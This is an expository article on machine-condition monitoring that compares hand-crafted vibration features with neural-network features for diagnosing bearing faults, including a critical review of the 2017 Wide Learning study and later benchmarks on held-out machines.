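# Hand-crafted and learned features in models of sensor signals: accuracy, interpretability and checking by experts

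## Sensor signals, hand-made features and learned features

Many machines and medical devices carry sensors that record one quantity over time, such as the acceleration of a motor housing or the voltage on a patient's skin. The resulting list of numbers in time order is a one-dimensional signal. Each number is a sample, and the sampling rate is the number of samples taken per second. Software that assesses a machine's condition from such a signal usually first reduces it to a smaller set of numbers, called features. A hand-crafted feature is computed with a formula that a person chose. A learned feature is computed by a neural network with weights fitted to data, and nobody gave it a meaning in advance.

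Much of the research on this choice concerns rolling-element bearings. A rolling-element bearing has an outer ring (the outer race) fixed in the housing, an inner ring (the inner race) that turns with the shaft, balls or rollers between the rings, and a cage that keeps the balls or rollers apart. In *Feature learning for bearing prognostics*, Abdel-aal, Onsy and colleagues (2025) attribute 45 to 55% of operational disruptions in rotating machinery to bearings.

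A standard set of bearing recordings comes from the Center for Intelligent Maintenance Systems (IMS) at the University of Cincinnati, and NASA distributes it. In each of three tests, the IMS team mounted four bearings on one shaft, loaded them with 6,000 pounds and ran them at 2,000 revolutions per minute until a part failed. The first test lasted 34 and a half days. For most of that run, accelerometers on the housings recorded a one-second snapshot of 20,480 samples per sensor every ten minutes. The test produced 2,156 snapshots, which add up to about 36 minutes of vibration.

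These recordings can be used for both diagnosis and prognosis. Howard (1994), in *A Review of Rolling Element Bearing Vibration "Detection, Diagnosis and Prognosis"*, a survey for the Australian defence department, describes diagnosis as determining the location and type of a fault, and prognosis as estimating the remaining life of the damaged bearing. Howard treats detection separately, as establishing only that something serious has changed. For diagnosis, the correct answers for the IMS recordings come from the inspection after each test. According to *A comprehensive review on convolutional neural network in machine fault diagnosis* (2020), the first test ended with inner-race damage in bearing 3 and roller damage in bearing 4, and the other two each ended with outer-race damage in one bearing. For prognosis, the correct value at any snapshot is the time left until the end of the test.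 The IMS team stopped the test when the metal debris on a magnetic plug passed a set level, so the point counted as failure is partly a convention. Prognosis models also have far less to learn from, because only four bearings failed, even though there are thousands of snapshots.

### Statistics of the samples

The simplest hand-crafted features ignore the order of the samples and describe only their sizes. For $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with mean $\bar x$, the three most common are

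$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \text{crest factor}=\frac{\text{peak}}{\text{RMS}},\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)^4}{\text{RMS}^4}.$$

The root mean square (RMS) measures how strong the vibration is overall. The peak is half the difference between the largest and smallest samples. Crest factor and kurtosis both measure how spiky the signal is. Kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so a few large ones dominate.

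In a signal of 1,000 samples, half at +1 and half at −1, the RMS, crest factor and kurtosis are all exactly 1. If five of the +1 samples change to +10 and five of the −1 samples change to −10, the mean square becomes (990 × 1 + 10 × 100)/1,000 = 1.99, so the RMS is about 1.41. The crest factor is 10/1.41, about 7.1. The mean fourth power is (990 + 10 × 10,000)/1,000 = 100.99, and dividing by 1.99² gives a kurtosis of about 25.5. Changing 1% of the samples therefore raises the RMS by 41% and the kurtosis more than twentyfold. Doubling every sample would double the RMS but leave the crest factor and kurtosis unchanged. Howard points out that RMS varies too much between machines for one snapshot to show a bearing's condition, whereas an undamaged bearing has a kurtosis near 3 and a crest factor near 3.5 whatever the vibration level.

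A damaged bearing produces spikes because each roller causes a short impact when it hits a pit in the metal. Howard took measurements on a gear test rig with a new bearing, then with a defect cut into the inner race, and computed the statistics over the whole frequency range and over its upper half.

| Frequency band | RMS, new (g) | RMS, damaged (g) | Kurtosis, new | Kurtosis, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
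| 0–40 kHz | 5.49 | 5.40 | 3.75 | 4.57 |
| 20–40 kHz | 0.48 | 1.69 | 3.48 | 25.36 |

The overall RMS fell slightly. The gears dominate the vibration below 10 kHz, and the bearing stands out only in the band where they are quiet, so even this simple feature depends on someone choosing the right band. Howard also warns that an artificially cut defect has sharper edges than natural damage, and that as real damage spreads, the impacts blur together and kurtosis falls back to the value for a healthy bearing. A low kurtosis can therefore mean either a healthy bearing or a badly damaged one.

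In *A comparison of signal analysis techniques*, Sacerdoti, Strozzi and Secchi (2023) found that kurtosis in the first IMS test rose from about 3 to over 70 on both bearings that failed, starting on day 28 for bearing 4 and day 31 for bearing 3. Readings from the two healthy bearings also changed slightly at the end, probably because vibration from their damaged neighbours travelled along the shaft.

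### Fault frequencies of a bearing

The rate of the impacts, unlike kurtosis, can identify which part is damaged, because it follows from the bearing's geometry. Let $f_r$ be the shaft's turning rate, $n$ the number of rollers in a row, $d$ the roller diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the roller centres) and $\phi$ the contact angle, at which the rollers press on the races. We assume that the rollers roll without slipping and that the outer race is stationary.

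The cage then moves at the average of the two races' surface speeds, so it turns at a little under half the shaft rate. Every roller passes a given point on the outer race once per turn of the cage, so rollers strike a pit there at $n$ times the cage rate. This is the ball pass frequency, outer race (BPFO). A pit on the inner race moves with the shaft, so rollers strike it at $n$ times the difference between the shaft rate and the cage rate (BPFI, for the inner race). Each roller spins about its own axis at that difference multiplied by the ratio of the inner-race diameter to the roller diameter.

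Sacerdoti and colleagues take the geometry of the IMS bearing, a Rexnord ZA-2115, from the data set's documentation: 16 rollers per row, $d$ = 0.331 inches, $D$ = 2.815 inches, $\phi$ = 15.17 degrees. At 2,000 revolutions per minute, $f_r$ is 33.33 Hz, and $\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi$ is 0.1135.

| Damaged part | Formula | IMS bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Outer race (BPFO) | $\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 236.4 Hz |
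| Inner race (BPFI) | $\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 296.9 Hz |
| Roller, spin rate (BSF) | $\frac{f_r D}{2d}\left[1-\left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)^2\right]$ | 139.9 Hz |
| Cage (FTF) | $\frac{f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 14.8 Hz |

A pit on a roller strikes the inner and outer races once each per spin, so the impacts occur at 279.8 Hz, twice the roller's spin rate.

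These numbers are easy to check, which is much of their appeal. The two race frequencies must add up to $n f_r$, and 236.4 + 296.9 = 533.3 = 16 × 33.33. The manufacturer's figures for the ZA-2115, as posted by a user of Engineering Stack Exchange, are 0.1217 for the outer race and 0.1617 for the inner. If these are cycles per second for each revolution per minute, however, they imply 17 rollers and an outer-race frequency of 243 Hz. The reply there quotes the original paper on the rig, *Wavelet filter-based weak signature detection method* (Qiu, Lee and colleagues, 2006), which gives 16 rollers. The recordings also fit 16 better, since Sacerdoti and colleagues found the outer-race peak at 238 Hz, closer to 236.4 than to 243.

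They attribute the remaining gap between 236 and 238 Hz to slip. Howard notes that some slip is almost always present, so engineers look for a peak near the computed frequency, not exactly at it. Using the wrong sampling rate can cause a larger error. The *Ims* data-set page gives a rate of 20 kHz but also describes one-second files of 20,480 points, which implies 20.48 kHz. An analysis at 20 kHz puts the 238 Hz peak at 232 Hz.

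### Spectra, short windows and wavelets

To find a repetition rate in a signal, the obvious tool is the Fourier transform. It compares the signal with a sine and a cosine wave at each of a series of frequencies and records how much of each the signal contains:

$$X[k]=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}x[m]\,e^{-j2\pi km/N}.$$

The power spectrum is $|X[k]|^2$ plotted against frequency. A one-second snapshot gives values 1 Hz apart, up to half the sampling rate, so 236 Hz and 297 Hz are easily distinguished.

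Looking for a fault's frequency in the spectrum often fails for bearings. MathWorks' *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a MATLAB tutorial, plots the spectrum of a bearing with a known inner-race fault and finds no clear pattern at the inner-race frequency of 118.9 Hz or its multiples. The impacts are so short that they spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies and make the surrounding metal ring at its natural frequencies, typically several thousand hertz. The signal therefore contains bursts of high-pitched ringing about 119 times a second, but almost no vibration at 119 Hz itself.

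Two refinements show the bursts. The short-time Fourier transform slides a window $w$ along the signal and computes a spectrum inside it at each position $t$:

$$\text{STFT}(t,f)=\int x(\tau)\,w(\tau-t)\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau}\,d\tau.$$

A shorter window locates events better in time and blurs them more in frequency. Wavelet coefficients replace the fixed window with a short wave packet $g$ that stretches or shrinks with the scale $a$:

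$$\text{WT}(b,a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt a}\int g^*\!\left(\frac{t-b}{a}\right)x(t)\,dt,$$

where $b$ is the position in time and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Howard used the Morlet wavelet, a sine-like wave under a bell-shaped curve. On the damaged gear rig the short-time Fourier transform picked out four ringing frequencies, at 15, 26, 34 and 39 kHz, but gave a poor picture of each burst's shape in time. The wavelet transform marked the leading edge of each impact sharply and smeared the four frequencies together.

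### The envelope spectrum

Envelope analysis targets the repetition rate directly by taking the spectrum of the envelope, which is the slowly varying outline of a fast oscillation. Its digital form has four steps.

1. Filter the signal to keep only a band around one of the ringing frequencies.
2. Take the Fourier transform, set all negative frequencies to zero, double the positive ones, and transform back. The result is a complex signal $a(t)+j\hat a(t)$. Its real part is the filtered signal, and its imaginary part $\hat a(t)$ is the Hilbert transform, the same signal with every component shifted by a quarter of a cycle.
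3. Compute the magnitude $\sqrt{a(t)^2+\hat a(t)^2}$. This is the envelope.
4. Take the Fourier transform of the envelope. This is the envelope spectrum.

Howard illustrates the procedure with a 5 kHz tone whose amplitude rises and falls by half its average level 500 times a second. The ordinary spectrum of that signal has lines at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 kHz but none at 500 Hz. Its envelope is $1+0.5\cos(2\pi\cdot 500\,t)$, and the spectrum of the envelope has a line at 500 Hz. In a bearing, the tone corresponds to the ringing of the metal and 500 Hz to the fault frequency.

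Each fault also leaves a pattern around its main line. A pit on the inner race passes through the loaded zone of the bearing once per shaft turn, so its impacts grow and fade at the shaft rate. This produces sidebands, extra lines on either side of the inner-race frequency (Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, 2025, *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*). A damaged roller passes through the loaded zone with the cage, so its sidebands lie one cage frequency apart. *Pattern Recognition of Bearing Faults using Smoother Statistical Features* (2015) reports both patterns in envelope spectra from a test rig, and a line without sidebands for an outer-race fault, which does not move.

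Faults are harder to identify in real recordings. On IMS bearing 4, Sacerdoti and colleagues found the outer-race lines, as well as roller lines at multiples of 282 Hz. On bearing 3, which had inner-race damage, the lines lay at 301 and 602 Hz. They decided that 301 Hz was too far from the expected inner-race frequency of 297 Hz and read it as a multiple of the shaft rate that the fault had excited. In the published version of their study, they accept that it might be the inner-race frequency after all. They also tried an automatic method that selects the filter band by its impulsiveness, but the fault did not dominate the band it selected. Gousseau, Antoni and colleagues (2016) had already remarked in *Analysis of the Rolling Element Bearing data set* that diagnosis from these signals is "not so obvious", even though the failed bearings are known.

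An engineer can turn the envelope spectrum into a single number. Ooijevaar, Pichler and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Vibration based Bearing Fault Diagnostic Methods*, describe one from the Belgian research centre Flanders Make:

$$F=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\text{SES}[k\nu_b]}{\text{SES}[0]},$$

where SES is the spectrum of the squared envelope and $\nu_b$ is the fault frequency of interest. The formula adds the heights of the first four multiples of that frequency and divides by the height at zero. The alarm goes off when $F$ reaches twice a baseline fitted to healthy data, so the method needs no examples of broken bearings.

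The study compared this method, and another that used bearing frequencies, with a general-purpose method that selected the most useful of 83 statistics. In a test that wore out a bearing in under a day, the two methods with bearing-specific features were more sensitive to the early fault. The Flanders Make method appeared to come last in a gearbox test, but the other two methods were trained and tested on the same bearing in the same mounting, and the study warns that their accuracy may be misleading. This is data leakage, in which training and test data share information that will be absent in use.

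### How networks learn features

All the features so far are based on someone's idea of what a fault does to a signal. A neural network starts without such an idea, and consists of a series of simple arithmetic layers whose multipliers, called weights, are initially random numbers.

In a one-dimensional convolutional network, the first layer consists of filters, each a short list of weights $w_0,\dots,w_{K-1}$. The network slides a filter along the signal and computes at each position $i$

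$$y[i]=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}w_j\,x[i+j]\Big),$$

where $b$ is one more fitted number. The output is large wherever the signal resembles the filter's own shape. A layer may hold dozens of filters. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, usually with steps in between that shorten the sequence, and a last layer turns the remaining numbers into a score for each possible fault. To train it, a programmer feeds in signals with known faults, measures the error in the scores, calculates how each weight contributed to that error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many thousands of rounds the filters have become whatever helped on the training signals.

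If a filter's weights are samples of a Morlet wavelet, the sum inside the brackets is a wavelet coefficient. The difference is that Howard chose the wave packet, while the network's weights were set by fitting.

At 20,480 samples per second, a filter of 64 weights covers 3.1 milliseconds, and outer-race impacts on the IMS bearing come 4.2 milliseconds apart. The filter can respond to the ringing after one impact but cannot measure the interval to the next. If the network uses the fault frequency at all, it must therefore derive it in later layers by combining many filters.

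An autoencoder learns without fault labels. Its encoder compresses a signal into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder tries to rebuild the signal from the code. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the code then serves as a set of learned features. The squared error depends mostly on how well the strong vibrations are rebuilt. In Howard's gear rig with the new bearing, the 20–40 kHz band carried under 1% of the signal's energy (0.48² against 5.49²). An autoencoder trained on those signals could discard the whole band with almost no increase in error, although the defect later showed best in that band.

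Abdel-aal and colleagues write that deep learning aims to extract a signal's hidden characteristics without manual work. They report that many recent systems combine hand-made and learned features, for example by converting the signal into a wavelet image before passing it to a convolutional network.

### Why learned features are hard to read

People can often recognise what the early filters of an image network respond to, because edges and patches of colour are familiar from photographs. Vibration signals have no such familiar features. A plot of a filter's 64 weights is a wavy line, and the stretches of signal that activate the filter are longer wavy lines. An engineer can take the filter's Fourier transform, which helps with the first layer, but nothing in training confines a filter to one frequency. Vibration from the IMS rig, for example, has steady spectral lines at 160 and 505 Hz,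 which Sacerdoti and colleagues attribute to the structure of the machine rather than a fault. A single filter's output could combine responses to one of those lines, a ringing frequency at 4,500 Hz and some noise.

There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose an autoencoder encodes a signal as eight numbers, and the first step of its decoder is linear. If the eight numbers are replaced with eight linear combinations of them, chosen so that the mixing can be reversed, the decoder can reverse it in that first step and produce the same reconstruction. Training on reconstruction error therefore doesn't favor a code in which one number represents outer-race damage over one that spreads this information across all eight.

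In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) examined a convolutional network that had correctly identified a faulty bearing. They used two methods to compute attributions, which are scores for how much each sample in the signal contributed to the classification, and coloured the raw signal by score. They concluded that it was hardly possible to find a concrete reason for the classification in the coloured signal. They therefore moved the scores into the envelope spectrum, where engineers already know what to look for.

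### Three senses of "interpretable"

Papers on these models call many different things interpretable. It helps to separate three claims, because one can be true of a model while the others are false.

One advantage of hand-crafted features is that they can describe something physical. Flanders Make's $F$ measures the strength of impacts at a particular part's fault frequency, and an engineer can dispute it before anyone trains a model. Not all hand-crafted features are this specific. The general-purpose method in the study by Ooijevaar and colleagues ended up with features such as the interquartile range and the average magnitude difference, which have formulas but don't indicate a particular kind of damage. Even a feature with a physical meaning doesn't settle the diagnosis. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa note that healthy bearings also show some activity at their "fault" frequencies, and Decker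 and colleagues show a real outer-ring fault with no usable peak at the fault frequency.

Another claim is that the whole model is small enough to follow from input to output. A model that compares one number with one threshold easily meets this standard, and a maintenance engineer could redo its decision by hand. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa argue that features should be transparent because certification in safety-critical machines requires understandable behaviour, and their features correspond to specific bearing failures. However, they predict remaining life from these features with a bagging regressor, which averages the outputs of many separately trained models. The inputs have a known meaning, but the calculation from them to the prediction is long. Conversely, a network with a few hundred weights can be short enough to write out in full and still compute features that correspond to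 nothing an engineer would recognise.

The third claim is that someone can explain a trained model, with attributions or a similar procedure, without changing it. Of the three claims, only this one can apply to a large network already in use, and Decker and colleagues did not need to retrain their network to explain it. But an explanation can be poor even when the model works well. Their explanation on the raw trace was useless, although the network had found the fault.

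## A 2017 study of features that engineers can check

In *Interpretable Feature Recommendation for Signal Analytics* (2017), Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and Mukherjee argued for hand-crafted features on practical grounds. They worked at the Kolkata laboratory of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company. In any project with sensor data, they argued, someone who knows the machine has to approve the model's features. They wrote that deep learning makes this difficult because the features it extracts from one-dimensional signals are not interpretable. Their experiments don't support their conclusions about accuracy. But they also give a physical interpretation of one feature from a bearing's signal, which can be checked because the cause of the bearing's failure is on record.

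### Four roles and seven steps

Banerjee and colleagues divide the work among four kinds of people. The domain expert understands the machine, for example as a mechanical engineer at the plant. The signal processing expert knows which algorithms suit the signal and how to set them. The machine learning expert analyses the data and designs the model, and the developer turns the result into software. They work through seven steps:

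1. The domain expert explains the goal.
2. The signal processing expert lists algorithms that could supply features.
3. The machine learning expert recommends a set of features, based on the data and on experience with similar problems.
4. The signal processing expert tunes the algorithms (the window length, for instance) and the machine learning expert tunes the model.
5. The domain expert checks whether the recommended features make sense.
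6. If they don't, which according to Banerjee and colleagues is often the case, the team repeats steps 2 to 5 with the domain expert's comments in hand.
7. The developer deploys the final system.

Step 5 is expert validation, and step 6 depends on it. If a feature turns out to be energy at the mains frequency, an engineer can tell the team to filter it out, but an engineer can't comment on a feature that is the output of one unit in the third layer of a network.

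The evidence for this account is a survey of 95 of the company's employees on seven projects, reported in *Automation of Feature Engineering for IoT Analytics* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2017). Most answered that listing and selecting features takes the most domain and technical knowledge. The abstract also calls feature selection the most time-consuming part, but according to the body of the paper, pre-processing, such as noise removal, takes longest to design. The projects used cameras, thermal imaging and body sensors, and none involved machine vibration. The survey results don't cover step 5, so the claim that deep learning makes validation hard is supported only by argument.

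### How Wide Learning makes and selects features

The group's method, Wide Learning, automates steps 2 to 4 and produces descriptions of the features for step 5. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2016) introduced it for medical signals in *Towards Wide Learning*. The method computes a very large number of hand-crafted features and uses the data to select which to keep.

The features come in three levels. Level 1 consists of the samples, the short-time Fourier transform and the discrete wavelet transform, which splits a signal into a few frequency bands, each half as wide as the one above it. The program picks the wavelet's shape from a library by comparing the ratio of energy to entropy that each shape gives on the signal. Level 2 summarises level 1 with statistics such as the standard deviation, kurtosis, spectral centroid (the average frequency, weighted by energy) and average distance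 between peaks. Level 3 contains ratios and derivatives of the level 2 features. The program computes a higher level only if the lower levels miss an accuracy target that the user sets. For a signal of 20,000 samples, Banerjee, Pal and colleagues give three different estimates of the total number of features: 600,000, 6 million and 12 million.

Two selection criteria then reduce this pool. One is minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR), which looks for the set of features that maximises either

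$$V-W\qquad\text{or}\qquad V/W.$$

$V$ measures relevance with the F-statistic, which is large when a feature's average differs between the classes by much more than the feature varies within each class. $W$ measures redundancy as the correlation between pairs of features. (*Towards Wide Learning* swaps these two descriptions, but the formulas only make sense this way.) For example, once the mean is subtracted from a signal, its RMS and standard deviation are equal. Either may be highly relevant, but the second adds nothing to the first, and $W$ penalises a set that contains both. The other criterion, maximum relevance, maximum significance (MRMS), maximises $J_{rel}+\beta J_{sig}$, where $J_{rel}$ scores a feature's relevance to the class, $J_{sig}$ scores its significance alongside another feature, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to significance.

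The program merges the two selections into one set of $k$ features and tests every non-empty subset with ordinary classifiers. There are $2^k-1$ of these, or 1,023 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Banerjee and colleagues consider more than thirty features impractical.

Most feature selection programs return only index numbers, such as "feature 48,113". Wide Learning also keeps a table that records the transform and technique used to make each feature and the feature's position in the result. An interpretation module looks up the selected features in this table and describes them in words. If the same feature appears in several time windows, the module lists it once. A domain expert can then give more weight to the kinds of features that seem physically sensible, and the program explores more of them.

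The library is general-purpose. The level 2 features that Banerjee, Pal and colleagues list do not include an envelope spectrum, and none of them depends on the geometry of a bearing. An engineer therefore has to work out afterwards how a selected feature relates to the machine. Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge that the program cannot find a feature that is not in the library.

### Data and results

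The bearing data come from the IMS run of 984 snapshots in which bearing 1 failed. Banerjee and colleagues labelled bearing 1's first 700 snapshots good and the next 282 bad, and dropped the last two because of missing values. They counted all snapshots from the other three bearings as good, which gave 3,932 records, 282 of them bad. A smaller set of 647 records combined the same 282 bad ones with 365 randomly chosen good ones. The third data set, MobiFall, contains 258 recordings of volunteers, 132 of them falls.

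The researchers compared Wide Learning with published manual features, with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with a few weighted mixtures of them, and with three kinds of neural network. These were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, a convolutional network (CNN), and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it. They also trained an MLP and an LSTM on the features that Wide Learning had selected. The first row of the table below is added for comparison and shows the score from always predicting the larger class.

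| Method | All bearing records | Bearing subset | Falls | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the larger class | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.51 | – |
| PCA | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 2, 2, 1 |
| MLP | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 3, 3, 4 |
| CNN | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 5, 5, 7 |
| LSTM on CNN outputs | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 6, 8, 9 |
| MLP on Wide's features | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 4, 4, 4.2 |
| LSTM on Wide's features | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 7, 9, 9.2 |
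| Manual features | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30, 30, 90 |
| Wide Learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1, 1, 0.2 |

Wide Learning matches the manual features in accuracy and appears to save a great deal of effort, though the effort figures are rough. For the same bearing run, Banerjee, Pal and colleagues put manual work at six months and Wide Learning at two days. Neither paper breaks its figures down, so it is unclear whether the one-day figure includes an engineer's check of the features. That figure presumably excludes the time spent building the library.

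### What the network scores show

The large gap in the table between hand-crafted and learned features may not mean that learned features are far worse. A program that answered "good" every time would also score 0.93 on the full bearing set, since 3,650 of the 3,932 records are good. Banerjee and colleagues write that the networks put every test record of both bearing sets into one class, and suggest that the networks probably had too little data.

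The results with Wide's own features suggest a different explanation. On the smaller bearing set, ordinary classifiers scored 1.0 with these features, so the features separate good from bad records almost perfectly. The MLP and the LSTM scored 0.55 and 0.56 with the same features, no better than always giving the same answer. Since ordinary classifiers succeeded on these inputs, the networks probably failed because of how they were trained. Banerjee and colleagues searched over network settings but don't report how they scaled the inputs, and features on very different scales can stall training.

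The group's other papers show the same pattern. In *Automation of Feature Engineering*, each bearing test set had 730 good and 282 bad records, so always answering "good" scores 72%. The MLP scored 71% after only five passes through the training data. In *Towards Wide Learning*, 2,488 of 3,153 heart sound recordings were normal, so always answering "normal" scores 79%, the same as the MLP.

The heart sounds came from a public competition, PhysioNet 2016, so Wide Learning could be compared with systems that its inventors had not trained. The winning system used 124 chosen features and deep learning to classify the recordings, and reached an accuracy of 0.89. The group's own entry with manual features reached 0.85, and Wide Learning, which selects features automatically, reached 0.84. This is only one data set, but the comparison is more believable than the one in the bearing table.

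### One failed bearing

Wide Learning's perfect scores on the bearing data are also weaker evidence than they look. Only one bearing failed in this run, so all 282 bad records come from the same sensor on bearing 1 in the last two days. Any split that puts bad records in both the training and the test data therefore puts the same bearing in both, which is data leakage. The classifier could succeed by recognising this bearing's signal in its final days, and the score can't show whether it would recognise damage in another bearing. Avoiding the leakage would mean splitting the data by bearing, which requires more than one failed bearing.

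The way Banerjee and colleagues divided the records makes it worse. They grouped similar records into clusters and then spread each cluster proportionally over the training, evaluation and test sets. This keeps the sets balanced, but it also ensures that the test records are similar to records in the training data.

The labels are also doubtful. The boundary at record 700 comes from earlier work, which placed it where statistics such as kurtosis began to change sharply. Wide Learning then selected kurtosis of the wavelet coefficients as one of its features, so the method partly rediscovered the rule behind the labels. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Bearing Anomaly Detection via Deep Variational Autoencoders* (2019), two algorithms put the start of damage earlier, at records 539 and 547, and a third put it at record 710. If the two early estimates are right, about 150 of the "good" records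 come from a damaged bearing, and the classifier learned to tell severe damage from everything before it, although the early stage matters more for maintenance.

### The cage and the outer race

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate how an expert can check features, using those that Wide Learning selected for the bearing data. With one-second windows, the list contained Fourier components at about 1,614, 1,830, 1,831 and 1,838 Hz, four statistics of the wavelet and Fourier coefficients, and a wavelet feature described as a harmonic at 14.3701 Hz. With half-second windows, the last entry was at 14.4991 Hz.

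The researchers compared this last feature with the bearing's characteristic frequencies and found that it was closest to the cage frequency, which they give as 14.7 Hz. They concluded that the shaft was not involved, that any other part might be, and that the cage frequency "seems to be the most causally related to failure". They suggested that the manufacturer could use such findings to prevent future defects.

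But the bearing failed at its outer race, not its cage. Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, checked the files against the data set's documentation. The run with 984 snapshots matches the documented second test, which ended with an outer-race failure in bearing 1. Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the interpretation study, give the same cause in a 2017 paper. A footnote in the interpretation study calls the data "Set 3", but the third test has 4,448 snapshots and also ended with an outer-race failure, so the study's conclusion would be wrong for either test.

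The vibration data are consistent with the documentation. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method*, looked for frequencies whose multiples appear as peaks throughout the spectrum. In record 510, about three and a half days into the test, they found one at 230.4 Hz and attributed it to the outer race. They had assumed a sampling rate of 20 kHz, and at the true rate of 20.48 kHz the frequency is 235.9 Hz, half a hertz from the computed outer-race frequency. In *Non-parametric Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition for extracting weak features* (2023), the envelope spectrum of record 534 has its highest peak at the outer-race frequency, after a step that discards the parts of the signal that have little in common with the whole.

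A pit in the outer race can produce a feature near the cage frequency even when the cage is intact. Each of this bearing's 16 rollers hits the pit once per turn of the cage, so the outer-race frequency is 16 times the cage frequency. If one roller is slightly larger than the rest, it hits the pit harder, and the pattern of impacts repeats once per cage turn, which can produce a line at the cage frequency.

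It is also doubtful that the feature measured anything at 14.4 Hz. Banerjee, Pal and colleagues use a four-level wavelet transform, and at a sampling rate of 20 kHz its lowest band runs from 0 to 625 Hz, which includes the cage, shaft, roller and both race frequencies. The interpretation study doesn't explain how a single frequency was obtained from this band. The four decimal places in the reported frequency can't be meaningful either, since even a one-second window gives values only every 1 Hz.

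The Fourier components, which Banerjee and colleagues did not interpret, may have been the better clue. Both they and Li and colleagues worked with a rate of 20 kHz, so their frequencies can be compared directly with the 230.4 Hz line that Li and colleagues found. The half-second list has a component at 1,153 Hz, close to five times 230.4 Hz (1,152 Hz), and the one-second list has one at 1,614 Hz, close to seven times (1,613 Hz). The rest lie within 14 Hz of the eighth multiple, 1,843 Hz. This could be partly coincidence, because a small change in the base frequency moves the higher multiples a lot. The match is looser with the 232 Hz that follows from the peak Sacerdoti and colleagues measured. But an engineer with these components and the bearing's data sheet would have had reason to inspect the outer race.

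The check failed even though the feature had a name, a formula and a frequency. Banerjee and colleagues matched one number in the list to the nearest entry in a table and treated the match as a cause, although feature selection only finds numbers that differ between two groups of records. They write that the interpretation helped domain experts analyse the probable cause of failure, but they don't say who the experts were or what they did. Nobody could have made this mistake, or any diagnosis, from the output of an unnamed unit in a network. The description of the feature was still useful because it made the claim specific enough for others to test against the documentation.

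### What became of the idea

TCS patented the approach in two parts. Biswas, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) hold a US patent on the layered feature recommendation with its exhaustive search. A second patent, *Signal analysis systems and methods for features extraction and interpretation thereof*, covers the interpretation module. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and Mukherjee filed it in February 2018, and the company received it in May 2020. A longer journal version, *A Wide Learning Approach for Interpretable Feature Recommendation for 1-D Sensor Data* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and Garain, 2019), covers several more data sets and again reports good performance with much less development time.

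Later work at the company stopped treating learned and hand-crafted features as competing alternatives. Wide Learning needs records labelled good or bad, which are expensive to obtain in most factories and hospitals. In *Unsupervised Feature Recommendation using Representation Learning*, Datta, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. A model learns its own representation of the signals, and that representation guides the choice of features.

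## Accuracy on bearings and machines the model has not seen

Wide Learning got its perfect scores on one failed bearing, with records from that bearing in both the training and the test data. In practice, a maintenance team replaces a failed bearing, and the model then has to assess one that was not in its training data. Two benchmarks from 2025 compared hand-crafted features with neural networks in tests closer to this situation. Scores in both were far below the near-perfect ones common in the literature. Together, the benchmarks are the best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable features.

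### Random folds and left-out groups

In *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025) built seven classification tasks from six public data sets, keeping one sensor per task and balancing the classes. On each task, they tried all 70 combinations of seven feature extraction methods, five selection methods and two classifiers. The extraction methods include statistical moments, Fourier coefficients and wavelet coefficients. A few are not strictly hand-crafted. For example, PCA fits its weights to the data, and one option passes the raw samples straight to the classifier.

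The competing networks were an MLP, a convolutional network, a ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) and WaveNet, an audio network whose spaced-out filters cover long stretches of signal. For each, an automatic search tried up to 100 settings within an hour.

Goodarzi and colleagues then scored everything twice, once with random folds and once with leave-one-group-out testing. The first method shuffles the examples, divides them into equal parts and uses each part once as the test set. The second holds back everything recorded under one condition or on one device. The table lists what they held back and how the best feature combination compared with the networks in each case.

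| Task | Signal | Group left out | Feature methods against networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic valve | Pressure | Cooler performance | Best, 97% accuracy |
| Hydraulic accumulator | Pressure | Cooler performance | Best, 85% accuracy |
| Carbon-fibre plate | Ultrasound | Position of the simulated damage | Best |
| Case Western bearings | Vibration | Motor load | Close second |
| Paderborn bearings | Vibration | Operating condition | Close second |
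| Naphthalene sensor | Gas sensor | Ethanol level | Close second |
| Electromechanical axis | Microphone | Device | All close to guessing |

With random folds, all models were nearly perfect on five of the seven tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish them. When a group was held out, only a few models stayed near perfect, and only on the Case Western and hydraulic valve tasks. Every method's accuracy fell almost to chance on the axis task, the only one in which the held-out group was a separate device.

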